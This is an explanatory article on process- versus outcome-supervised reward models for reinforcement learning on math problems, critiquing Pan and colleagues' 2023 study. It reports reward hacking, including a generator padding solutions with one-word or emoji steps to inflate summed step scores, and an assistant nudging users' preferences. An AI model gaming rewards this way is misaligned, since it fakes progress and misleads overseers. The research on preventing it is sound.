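# Let's Reinforce Step by Step: process and outcome rewards in training language models on mathematics

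## Outcome and process supervision before November 2023

A language model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning receives a reward for each solution it writes, based on either the whole solution or each step of the reasoning. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a small model. Step rewards raised its accuracy on grade-school word problems but lowered it on competition problems. The drop was surprising because OpenAI had reported six months earlier that judging each step worked better on those same competition problems.

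### Two ways to mark one solution

The generator is the language model that writes solutions. A reward model is a second model, trained on labeled solutions to score what the generator writes. Outcome supervision gives each solution a single label, usually by checking whether the final answer is right. A reward model trained this way is an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) and gives one score per solution. Process supervision labels every step, and the resulting process-supervised reward model (PRM) gives one score per step.

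Outcome and process labels differ when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from one of their models at DeepMind. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. It first correctly calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

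An answer check labels this whole solution correct, but a person marking steps labels the first step correct and the second incorrect. DeepMind's rules also make the final line incorrect, since everything from the first major mistake onward counts as wrong. An answer check can't catch a trace error, which is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. Its big advantage is that a program can do it at almost no cost, whereas somebody has to read the solution to label its steps.

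Two sets of problems recur in this research. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with 1,319 in the test set. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a much harder set, MATH, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded them from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and put every final answer in a marked box so that a program could compare it with the known one. The language models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 out of 20.

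### Selecting solutions and training the generator

The simpler way to use a reward model leaves the generator unchanged. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used as the answer. Cobbe and colleagues did this on GSM8K with N = 100 and what would later be classed as an ORM. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator thirty times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter model, however, accuracy rose until N reached 400 and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to solutions that fool the reward model, since with enough samples some wrong solution will get a very high score.

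The other use of a reward model is to train the generator to write better solutions. The standard algorithm for this in 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had developed for simulated robots and Atari games. In rough outline, the generator writes a batch of solutions and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text onward. If the reward is higher than the critic's estimate, the tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time) that led to it get a positive "advantage", and training makes them more probable. If the reward is lower, training makes them less probable.

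The "proximal" part limits how far one batch can move the generator. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that squeezing many updates out of the same batch often changed a model destructively. Their remedy compares each token's new probability with its old one. Write $\rho_t$ for that ratio and $A_t$ for the advantage; PPO then maximises the average of

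$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the given range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, so the update has no reason to push further.

Clipping keeps each update small, but thousands of small updates can still carry the generator a long way, into kinds of text where the reward model's scores mean very little. This is the danger Cobbe and colleagues ran into at 400 samples, and it is worse in training, because the generator keeps learning from whatever scored well. Raising the reward without doing the task better is known as reward hacking. The usual defence is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used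 one to keep the trained model from moving too far from the original. At every token the generator pays

$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is its current probability for that token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets the price. A token that has gone from 1% to 10% costs about 2.3β. The paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the charge token by token for the same reason. In the usual arrangement, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the text, while the KL charges fall all along it.

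### DeepMind's comparison of 2022

Uesato and colleagues trained the generator a year before Pan and colleagues did, and found that ORM and PRM performed almost equally well. They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and trained it with expert iteration instead of PPO. In each round, the generator writes many candidates (96 at a time in this study), a rule selects the best, and the researchers fine-tune the generator on the selected text as if an expert had written it. The improved generator then writes the next batch. They ran five rounds and kept the one with the lowest test error, which probably makes all the results look slightly better than they should.

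Each training method applies supervision through its rule for choosing which solutions to keep. Final-answer training uses no reward model and keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. ORM training keeps the complete solution with the highest ORM score. PRM training builds a solution one step at a time. At each step, the generator proposes 96 candidates, and the solution continues from the one with the highest PRM score.

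The starting point also matters. Some runs began with a generator that DeepMind had already fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Others began with the raw model and five worked examples in its prompt, so hardly any human reasoning went into the training. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. In the "96 samples" column, a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions; the PRM row used a PRM, and the other rows used an ORM. Trace error is the percentage of chosen solutions containing a wrong step, counting only those with a right answer.

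| Start | Trained on | Answer error, 96 samples | Answer error, one solution | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Final answers | 14.2% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | 12.7% | 31.2% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | 12.9% | 34.4% | 3.8% |
| Five examples | Final answers | 16.6% | 36.4% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM scores | 13.8% | 31.5% | 5.5% |

The gap between 12.7% and 12.9% is about three questions out of 1,319. The trace errors are just as hard to tell apart, because they rest on 200 solutions per model and the human raters often disagreed. The ORM-trained model's trace error is 3.4%, but it would be 0.0% if both raters had to object and 6.8% if one objection were enough. The one-solution column is a better measure of what the generator had learned, since no reward model helps it there, and the ORM-trained model did 3.2 points better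 in that column.

Training on final answers alone produced respectable answers but much worse reasoning. Trace error was 19.8% with majority voting and still 12.4% with an ORM choosing among the solutions. Uesato and colleagues conclude that final-answer training leaves trace error at 12.4% or more, but this holds only for generators that started from five examples. For generators that started from human solutions, trace error was 12.1% with majority voting and 3.7% with an ORM. Human solutions are also a form of process supervision, so this doesn't undermine the paper's general point that good reasoning needs supervision of the reasoning or something close to it.

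DeepMind's outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) behaved much like a process-supervised one. It made a prediction after every step, but its training data gave all the steps in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was correct. On solutions that people had marked step by step, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers.

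So the two reward models in this study were not very different. The PRM also started as a copy of the ORM, because DeepMind had only 1,560 solutions with step labels, too few to train a PRM from scratch. DeepMind then trained the copy on those labels at a very low learning rate. A tie between the two models is therefore weak evidence about process supervision at scale.

### OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*

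In May 2023, OpenAI applied process supervision at scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned their larger models from GPT-4, used MATH instead of GSM8K, and collected far more human labels than earlier work. They released the labels as a public dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The 12,000 problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

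For PRM800K, OpenAI looked for convincing failures rather than sampling the generator's solutions at random, because a solution with an obvious mistake teaches a reward model little. These were solutions that its current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. After each round of labelling, OpenAI retrained the PRM and repeated the search. In small-scale tests, this selection method improved data efficiency by a factor of about 2.6. It also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers. Although 73.1% of the steps are correct, only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. Lightman and colleagues thought this imbalance would be a problem for a model learning whole-solution labels, so they trained their ORM on a separate set of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as large as PRM800K.

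They then had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. In the conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), selection by the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, selection by the ORM 72.4%, and majority voting, which needs no reward model, 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as that number rose, a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues had seen, while the PRM held steady.

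Since the PRM and the ORM had learned from different solutions, the kind of supervision can't explain all of the 5.8-point gap. Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with small models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They labelled one set of solutions in three ways: step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the large PRM, and whole-solution labels from an answer check. Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, ahead of the answer check, because the large PRM can reject a solution like Tyrion's, which the answer check passes. The remaining gap between the large PRM's step labels and its whole-solution labels, which is the best evidence in the paper, shows the value of knowing where the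 mistake is.

The PRM also outperformed the ORM on questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, taken from recent AP science and calculus exams and the AMC mathematics competitions. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, the PRM got 72.9% right and the ORM 63.8%. (The text gives 224 questions, but the subject counts add up to 234.) Part of this gap reflects the ORM's weakness on the three AP subjects, where it scored below plain majority voting. On the AMC questions, which are the closest to MATH, the PRM scored 53.2% and the ORM 49.1%, a difference of three or four questions.

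Lightman and colleagues explain the PRM's advantage by credit assignment, which means working out which steps are responsible for a result. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which only the third of five steps is wrong, but outcome supervision penalises all five. The training signal doesn't identify which step caused the failure. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds little information, whereas step labels show where the first error occurs. Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind's near-tie is consistent with this explanation, because in their own results a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and did better only with more labels.

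OpenAI trained the reward model in these experiments but didn't use it to train the generator. Each experiment used one fixed generator, and the paper calls reinforcement learning a natural next step that is "intentionally not the focus of this work". Readers of OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), could easily have missed this, because it begins by describing a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", when the model trained on steps was the PRM. A reward model that picks well from a fixed set of solutions may not be good for training a generator, because the generator keeps producing new solutions during training and drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates.

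### The alignment argument

Process supervision also attracted people who worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The DeepMind and OpenAI papers both cite an argument made in April 2022 by Ought, an organisation building AI tools for research. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) points out that we often trust a result because we understand how it came about. Engineers expected the James Webb telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, although they had no track record to go by. We have no such reason to trust an AI system optimised for outcomes. Its measure of success is always a proxy, and a capable enough system will find unwanted ways to score well on it. Ought adds that for questions such as the effects of a policy over decades, there are no outcomes to train on.

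Uesato and colleagues illustrate the worry with an assistant that is rewarded for users' overall satisfaction and could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its merits instead, a later change in the users' tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the nudge. But the judges have to understand the actions well enough to assess them, and for a task like laying out a computer chip that takes an expert. The written steps also may not match the computation inside the network, in which case approving them proves less than it seems to. Ought itself concedes that machine learning has a long history of "outcomes winning" over more structured methods.

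Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and developers under competitive pressure may refuse to accept it. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse, and it had also solved more problems in OpenAI's tests. Lightman and colleagues therefore claimed a "negative alignment tax", while saying that nobody knew how far it would hold outside mathematics. According to the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained on outcome rewards alone, has since put the superiority of process supervision in doubt. The claim of a negative tax went a bit far even on the evidence of 2023. The safety benefit is a generator that has learned to reason in ways people approve of, which requires training it on step rewards. OpenAI had measured performance only by using reward models to select among generated solutions.

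## The experiment and how it differs from OpenAI's

Sarah Pan was still at high school when she and three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell trained a generator on step rewards, something OpenAI had left for later. Pan attended Phillips Academy and belonged to MIT PRIMES, a programme that pairs high-school students with graduate students and professors for a research project. Her mentors were Vladislav Lialin, then a PhD student, and Anna Rumshisky, a professor. Sherin Muckatira was the fourth author. In Jeremy Howard's interview *Sarah Pan, teenage AI wizard*, Pan recalls that the project began in early 2023 as a study of bias in language models. The team noticed that the models' statements often didn't follow from one another, so they turned to logical reasoning. They then built on the method in OpenAI's paper. Howard adds that they had much less computing power than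 they would have liked.

Sources differ on where the paper appeared. The preprint's footer gives R0-FoMo, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in December 2023, but the workshop's list of accepted papers doesn't include it (R0-FoMo, 2023). The catalogue ML Anthology lists the paper by Pan and colleagues under the Instruction workshop at the same conference, which is probably right. That workshop invited four-page extended abstracts, promised double-blind review and was non-archival, meaning that it published no proceedings (*Call for Papers*, 2023). So this was a short, reviewed paper for a venue meant for early results, and it makes sense to read it as a first experiment.

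### The training pipeline

The generator was OPT-1.3B, an open language model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on MATH and on AMPS, a much larger collection of practice problems released with MATH. They did not use GSM8K at this stage.

They then trained two reward models on PRM800K. Both started from DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft model with about 300 million parameters that is better suited to classifying text than writing it. The PRM learned to predict the label on each step, and the ORM learned to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step. They trained the critic for PPO on the same objective as the ORM.

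Finally, they ran PPO on problems from both GSM8K and MATH. They could use the ORM's output directly as the reward, but had to combine the PRM's step scores into a single reward, for example by taking their average, maximum or minimum. They compared several such rules.

The paper defines the ORM's reward as the probability that the solution contains a misstep, but PPO would then push the generator towards mistakes. The reward was presumably the probability of *no* misstep, which is consistent with the ORM-trained generator's improvement on MATH.

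### The results

Training on ORM scores raised accuracy on MATH by 17% or 18% (the paper gives both figures) and didn't help on GSM8K. With the PRM, the maximum rule raised accuracy on GSM8K by 33%, while the average and minimum rules didn't improve it. On MATH, the generator did worse after reinforcement learning with any of the PRM rules than before it.

The published abstract mentions only the PRM's results. An earlier version, printed in MIT PRIMES's *Thirteenth Annual Fall-Term PRIMES Conference* (2023) for Pan's talk that October, also includes the ORM's results, which were a gain on MATH and no effect on GSM8K. The omission matters because the two reward models had the same architecture and training solutions, so the ORM's gain on MATH affects how to interpret the PRM's drop there.

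All of these percentages are relative. A generator that goes from 3.0% to 3.5% has improved by about 17% but still fails more than 96% of problems. The accuracies in this experiment were that low. When Pan and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, one run reached 0.5% on GSM8K and 2.6% on MATH, and the other reached 1.5% on both.

### How many problems is an 18% gain?

The paper plots its main accuracies as bars and has no table of them, so checking the gains requires an assumption about the starting point. Suppose the generator began by solving 3% of the 500 MATH test problems that PRM800K leaves out. That is 15 problems. A gain of 17% or 18% is then about half a percentage point, or three more problems. The standard error of a 3% accuracy on 500 problems is

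$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.0076$$

or 0.76 percentage points, which is more than the whole gain.

That calculation is a little too strict, because it treats the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of problems. If both generators answered the same problems, we can compare them using only the problems that one solved and the other didn't. The best case for the ORM is that the trained generator solved the same 15 problems as before training, plus three more. Even then, if training had made no difference, each of those three problems would have been equally likely to favour either generator, and all three would have favoured the same one by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%.

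The starting accuracy would have to be much higher for the result to be statistically significant. To get below the usual 5% threshold, the generator would have to solve six new problems and still solve every problem it solved before, and an 18% gain amounts to six problems only if the generator started at about 6.7%. A larger test set would help more. On all 5,000 MATH test problems, the same gain would be about one and a half standard errors of the difference. But PRM800K contains solutions to 4,500 of those problems, so the reward models would have been trained on labelled solutions to most of the test.

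The GSM8K result is stronger because the test set has 1,319 questions and the relative gain is nearly twice as large. If the generator started at 3%, a 33% gain takes it from about 40 correct answers to 53. That would pass the 5% significance threshold if the trained generator missed no more than about a dozen of the 40 questions it originally got right, which is quite possible. If it started at 1.5%, the gain is only about seven questions, and the result would pass only if the trained generator missed no more than one it originally got right. The 33% also comes from one of several aggregation rules, and the best of several noisy results usually overstates the real gain.

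These calculations account only for random variation in the choice of test questions. Reinforcement learning also varies randomly, because two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can produce noticeably different generators. Pan and colleagues report no repeated runs. Lightman and colleagues averaged each result over three seeds in their small-scale comparison, which involved no reinforcement learning.

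The runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes for different aggregation rules. Tuning each rule separately makes sense because an average and a minimum produce rewards of different sizes, so a learning rate that suits one may be far too high for the other. But the gap between the maximum rule and the average rule could then come partly from the tuning. If the team chose the settings based on test accuracy, the best results would also be somewhat inflated.

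The drop on MATH is a bit more believable than any single number in the paper, because it happened under every PRM rule. But the runs aren't independent, since they share one PRM, one critic and one starting accuracy. If the original generator scored high on the MATH test by chance, every rule would appear to have made it worse. The ORM's gain over the same starting accuracy counts against that explanation, but this evidence rests on only those three problems.

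### Easy for whom?

Pan and colleagues conclude that process rewards helped with simple reasoning and hurt with complex reasoning. GSM8K is certainly easier than MATH for people, but it isn't clear that it was easier for this generator, which had been fine-tuned on MATH and AMPS but not on GSM8K before reinforcement learning. In the single-dataset runs, its accuracy on GSM8K was never higher than on MATH, and in one of them it was a fifth as high.

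Lightman and colleagues avoided this issue by sorting MATH problems into five groups by how often their generator solved them. The PRM beat the ORM in every group. Their results therefore give no reason to expect process supervision to stop working as problems get harder, at least when the PRM only has to choose among solutions.

Another difference between GSM8K and MATH could matter just as much. The reward models were trained on PRM800K, which consists entirely of MATH problems, so their training data included thousands of labelled solutions to competition problems and none to grade-school word problems. This makes it more surprising that the PRM helped on GSM8K and hurt on MATH. The ORM, as one would expect, helped on MATH and had no effect on GSM8K.

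Accuracy could also rise more easily on GSM8K without better reasoning. The generator was first trained on these word problems during PPO, and with accuracy at 1% or 3%, it might gain a dozen correct answers just by learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly. This can't explain the whole gain, since the average and minimum rules used the same prompts without the same benefit, but final-answer accuracy can't rule out that it explains part of it.

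The paper set out to improve how the model reasons, but it measured only final answers. DeepMind's study the year before had paid people to look for wrong steps in solutions with right answers. Doing the same here would have meant reading perhaps 50 solutions per generator. For such a weak generator, a better measure would be the number of correct steps before the first mistake. Final-answer accuracy scores a solution zero whether it goes wrong in the first line or the last, and about 97% of this generator's solutions scored zero. Step rewards could have improved the reasoning in many of them without changing the reported accuracy.

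### Differences from *Let's Verify Step by Step*

"Let's Reinforce Step by Step" uses the same dataset as OpenAI's paper and has nearly the same title, but the two differ in almost everything else, so it is not a failed replication of OpenAI's work.

| | Lightman and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the reward model | Choosing among finished solutions | Training the generator with PPO |
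| Generator | Fine-tuned from GPT-4, plus a smaller one | OPT-1.3B |
| Reward models | Fine-tuned from GPT-4, plus smaller ones | DeBERTa-v3, about 300 million parameters |
| Who wrote the solutions they learned from | The generator they would later judge | OpenAI's GPT-4-based generator |
| Meaning of a bad ORM label | Wrong final answer (main experiment) | At least one wrong step |
| ORM's training data | 100 random solutions per problem | PRM800K only |

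The difference in the first row alone makes the results compatible, because a reward model that is good at selecting solutions from a fixed pool can still provide a poor reward signal in training.

The mismatch between generators may be just as important. Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions only from their large generator, and the PRM then scored more solutions from that same generator. In their small-scale tests, too, they trained the reward models on a small generator's own solutions. Pan and colleagues used labels on GPT-4's mistakes to judge OPT-1.3B's. PRM800K is especially ill-suited to this because OpenAI deliberately filled it with wrong solutions that its PRM had rated highly. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that fails on 97% of problems will usually fail in cruder ways, and a reward model trained to spot subtle errors in fluent solutions may not score incoherent ones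 sensibly.

PRM800K's labels also mostly stop at the first wrong step. This hardly matters when a PRM scores a strong generator's solutions by multiplying the step scores, because one very low score makes the product low whatever the later scores are. But if a weak generator makes a mistake in its second line, most of the solution comes after the point where the human labels would have stopped. The PRM still scores those later steps, despite having little training on steps like them, and their scores can affect the reward if it is the average or maximum of the step scores.

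The ORM's label is unusual because it records whether people had found a wrong step, not whether the final answer is right. Both of the paper's reward models therefore depend on human step labels. They were trained on the same solutions and the same human judgments, and only the PRM's labels marked where the mistake was, which makes the comparison cleaner in one respect than OpenAI's main experiment. But the ORM's gain on MATH is no evidence about the effect of rewarding correct answers, which is what most people now mean by outcome rewards.

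OpenAI had tried almost the same label in its small-scale tests, where the large PRM labelled a solution correct only if it accepted every step. Lightman and colleagues considered this a more relevant baseline than checking the final answer, because MATH probably has unusually many solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Training on step labels still gave better results in those tests, so the choice of label can't explain why the ORM did better on MATH in "Let's Reinforce Step by Step".

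The ORM's training data should also have held it back. Lightman and colleagues wrote that training an ORM only on PRM800K would be "problematic" because so few of the dataset's solutions are correct. A model that labelled every solution as containing a wrong step would be right at least 85% of the time without having learned anything. The PRM's step labels were much better balanced, yet the ORM was the reward model that helped on MATH. This difference in training data can't explain the ORM's better result, and it makes the PRM's failure more puzzling.

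The critic is a more likely cause, since it may have given the ORM an advantage. A critic that has learned the ORM's objective initially predicts ORM rewards roughly correctly. Its predictions could be far off for an average or maximum of step scores, and until it adjusts, PPO may reinforce bad solutions or discourage good ones. How much this affected the results depends on how quickly the critic adapted, but the comparison would have been fairer with a separate critic for each reward.

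### Were the models too small?

Pan and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too small, and cite OpenAI's paper for the view that size is crucial. But in that paper, Lightman and colleagues wrote that their small-scale results suggest large models "are not necessary to observe benefits from process supervision".

OpenAI's small models used 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, but a model of that scale can still be much more capable than a 300-million-parameter DeBERTa. OpenAI also gave them extra training on about a billion tokens of mathematical text. Its results therefore show that process supervision can work at a scale far below GPT-4's, but leave open whether it works at the scale of Pan and colleagues' experiment.

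Size also doesn't easily explain why the two reward models behaved differently. The ORM was as small as the PRM, yet it raised accuracy on MATH. Size could explain the difference if judging single steps were harder for a small model than judging whole solutions, but OpenAI's credit-assignment argument implies that the ORM's task is the harder one to learn. A model with 300 million parameters may be able to recognise a generally shaky solution but not check a line of algebra, though the experiment offers no direct evidence of that.

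Best-of-N selection could test, with little effort, whether the problem was the PRM itself or its use in PPO. The fine-tuned OPT-1.3B could write a few hundred solutions to each MATH problem, and both reward models could choose among them. If the PRM chose worse than the ORM, the PRM itself would be at fault, whether because of its size or because it had learned from another model's mistakes. If it chose better, as OpenAI's did, its step scores would be sound and the problem would have come from turning them into a reward for PPO.

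## How step scores become a reward

Pan and colleagues reduced the PRM's step scores to a single number and paid it out at the end of the solution. For a solution with n tokens and m steps, where the PRM gives the steps scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the reward at token t was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t & \text{if } t < n \\ -\beta k_n + f(s_1, \dots, s_m) & \text{if } t = n \end{cases}$$

Here $k_t$ is how much the token's log-probability has changed since reinforcement learning began, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $f$ is the aggregation rule. (The paper prints the KL term with a plus sign, but the term must lower the reward to act as a penalty.) The ORM runs worked the same way, with the ORM's score in place of $f$. Since the score is added only at the last token, the generator never received a reward for an individual step, even in the "process" runs. Pan and colleagues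 left step-by-step rewards to future work.

### Four aggregation rules

Multiplying the step scores gives the probability that every step is right. OpenAI used this product to select solutions. With the average, good steps can make up for a bad one, while the minimum uses only the worst step's score. The maximum uses only the best step's score, on the idea that one decisively good step might be enough to reach the right answer.

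Suppose the PRM scores the steps of solution A at 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and every step of solution B at 0.8. A probably contains a mistake in its third step, and B is unremarkable but sound.

| Rule | A | B | A, capped at 0.7 | B, capped at 0.7 | Shift in odds towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 2.4 times |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
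| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 7.4 times |

Without the cap, the product and the minimum give B a clearly higher reward, the average scores the two solutions almost equally, and the maximum gives the higher reward to the solution with the mistake. The table also shows capped rewards because Pan and colleagues clipped theirs at 0.7. The last column uses the capped rewards and the paper's KL coefficient, $\beta = 0.2$. Under a KL penalty, the optimal generator multiplies each solution's original probability by $e^{f/\beta}$ and rescales, so a reward 0.4 higher for B multiplies its probability relative to A's by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Real training runs rarely get that far, but the column shows what each rule pushes the generator towards.

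The paper's formulas for the average and the product run over the n tokens instead of the m steps. This is probably loose notation, since the PRM learned to score only the last token of each step. If the code did divide by the number of tokens, A's average in a 100-token solution would be about 0.03, and the average rule would have had almost no effect on training.

### What the cap does to the maximum rule

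Pan and colleagues say only that they clip rewards at 0.7. That the cap applies to the aggregated score is an inference from DeepSpeed-Chat, an open training library they cite for how they set up the critic. The GitHub user CZH-THU quotes its code in a bug report, *Compute_rewards in PPO*, and that code caps the score of the whole solution just before adding it to the last token. Pan and colleagues don't say that they used this code. If they capped each step score before aggregating, the averages for A and B would differ again, at 0.60 and 0.70, but the maximum would still be 0.70 for both.

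The maximum rule gave the full reward to any solution with one step scoring above 0.7. Opening steps often just restate the problem, so most coherent solutions probably qualified. The generator would then have learned to write at least one passable step, which may have helped a model that failed almost every problem. The rule's success on GSM8K is therefore weaker evidence that feedback on steps improved the reasoning. The cap would have mattered much less for the minimum and the product, which seldom reach 0.7 when most solutions contain an error.

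### Long and short solutions

The product is also biased, in favor of shorter solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, slightly less than three steps at 0.85. The maximum favors longer solutions, because every extra step is another chance at a high score. If each step independently had a 20% chance of scoring above 0.9, a four-step solution would contain such a step 59% of the time and a ten-step solution 89% of the time.

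Lightman and colleagues noticed that the product of step scores is slightly biased against long solutions, but this hardly affected their selection results. Selecting solutions by the product gave correct answers to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as bad instead of good, the product got 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. The two methods therefore differed by two or three problems out of 500.

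Flaws in the reward matter more during training, because the size of the reward matters as well as the ranking, and the generator can learn to merge two steps into one if that raises the product of the step scores.

### Which step gets the credit?

The return at a step is the total reward from there to the end of the solution. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Pan and colleagues don't; they set the discount factor to 1. When the only reward comes at the end, every step in a solution therefore has the same return, ignoring the KL penalties. Under the minimum rule, solution A's good first step and bad third step both have a return of 0.3.

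The PRM was supposed to improve credit assignment, but aggregating its step scores into one reward loses most of that advantage. Any finer distinction between steps had to come from the critic. PPO passes the gap between the reward and the critic's estimate back through the text. At the paper's setting, this signal shrinks by 5% per token, so a token 50 places from the end gets about 8% of it and a token 100 places from the end gets 0.6%. The training signal for early steps therefore depended almost entirely on changes in the critic's estimates along the way, and Pan and colleagues had trained the critic on whole-solution labels. *PRPO* (2026) similarly argues that newer methods that combine PRM scores into one reward per solution underuse the step-level information.

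### Paying for every step

The obvious alternative is to reward each step with its score as soon as it ends. The return at a step is then the sum of its score and all later scores. This is the usual objective for step rewards, as set out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). For A, the returns at the four steps are 3.05, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9. But adding an easy fifth step with a score of 0.9 raises all of them by 0.9. Even without that step, A has a higher return than a flawless three-step solution, which can have a return of at most 3.

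In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that summing PRM scores led a generator to pad its solutions. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with PPO, using an answer check plus summed PRM scores as the reward. A right answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1, so six padding steps at 0.9 earned more reward than solving the problem. The generator began writing long strings of tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored many of these at only 0.1 or 0.2, but each still added to the total. Training on the answer check alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With summed PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

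Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One, called clip, replaces each score with

$$\min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.8$, A's steps earn 0, 0, −0.5 and 0, and B's earn nothing. Good steps no longer bring in any reward, so padding is pointless. This differs from the 2023 cap, which left good steps with a positive reward and erased differences between solutions.

The other remedy, delta, gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer check already covers it. A's rewards become 0.05, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to returns of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Each step's return except the last equals its own score, regardless of what comes later.

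Clip alone reached 30.3%, delta alone 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%. Together they solved 43 more of MATH's 5,000 test problems than the answer check alone, a difference of less than one standard error. Better evidence that the repaired step scores help comes from all six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, where the combination beat the answer check alone on nearly every measure. Adding an ORM's score changed nothing, presumably because the answer check already gave the same information more accurately.

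Rewards based on differences are still in use. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, rewards each step by how much a measure of progress has changed since the previous step. An agent that breaks working code and then repairs it therefore only regains the reward it lost. *SWE-MILE* says that such rewards "naturally prevent reward hacking", but that depends on the measure being hard to raise without real progress.

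The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which each step's reward is the logarithm of its probability of being correct. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so A's total is log 0.23, or about −1.47, and the third step accounts for −1.20 of that. The total still reflects the whole solution, as it does under the product rule, but most of the penalty now falls on the step most likely to be wrong. This version is also biased against long solutions, because an extra step can never raise the total.

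### PURE and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summation is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, defines the return by the worst step instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_1, \dots, s_m) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

For A, this gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The steps before the mistake get the same low reward as the mistake because they led up to it. The step after it gets neither credit nor blame, so adding an easy step at the end doesn't change the reward.

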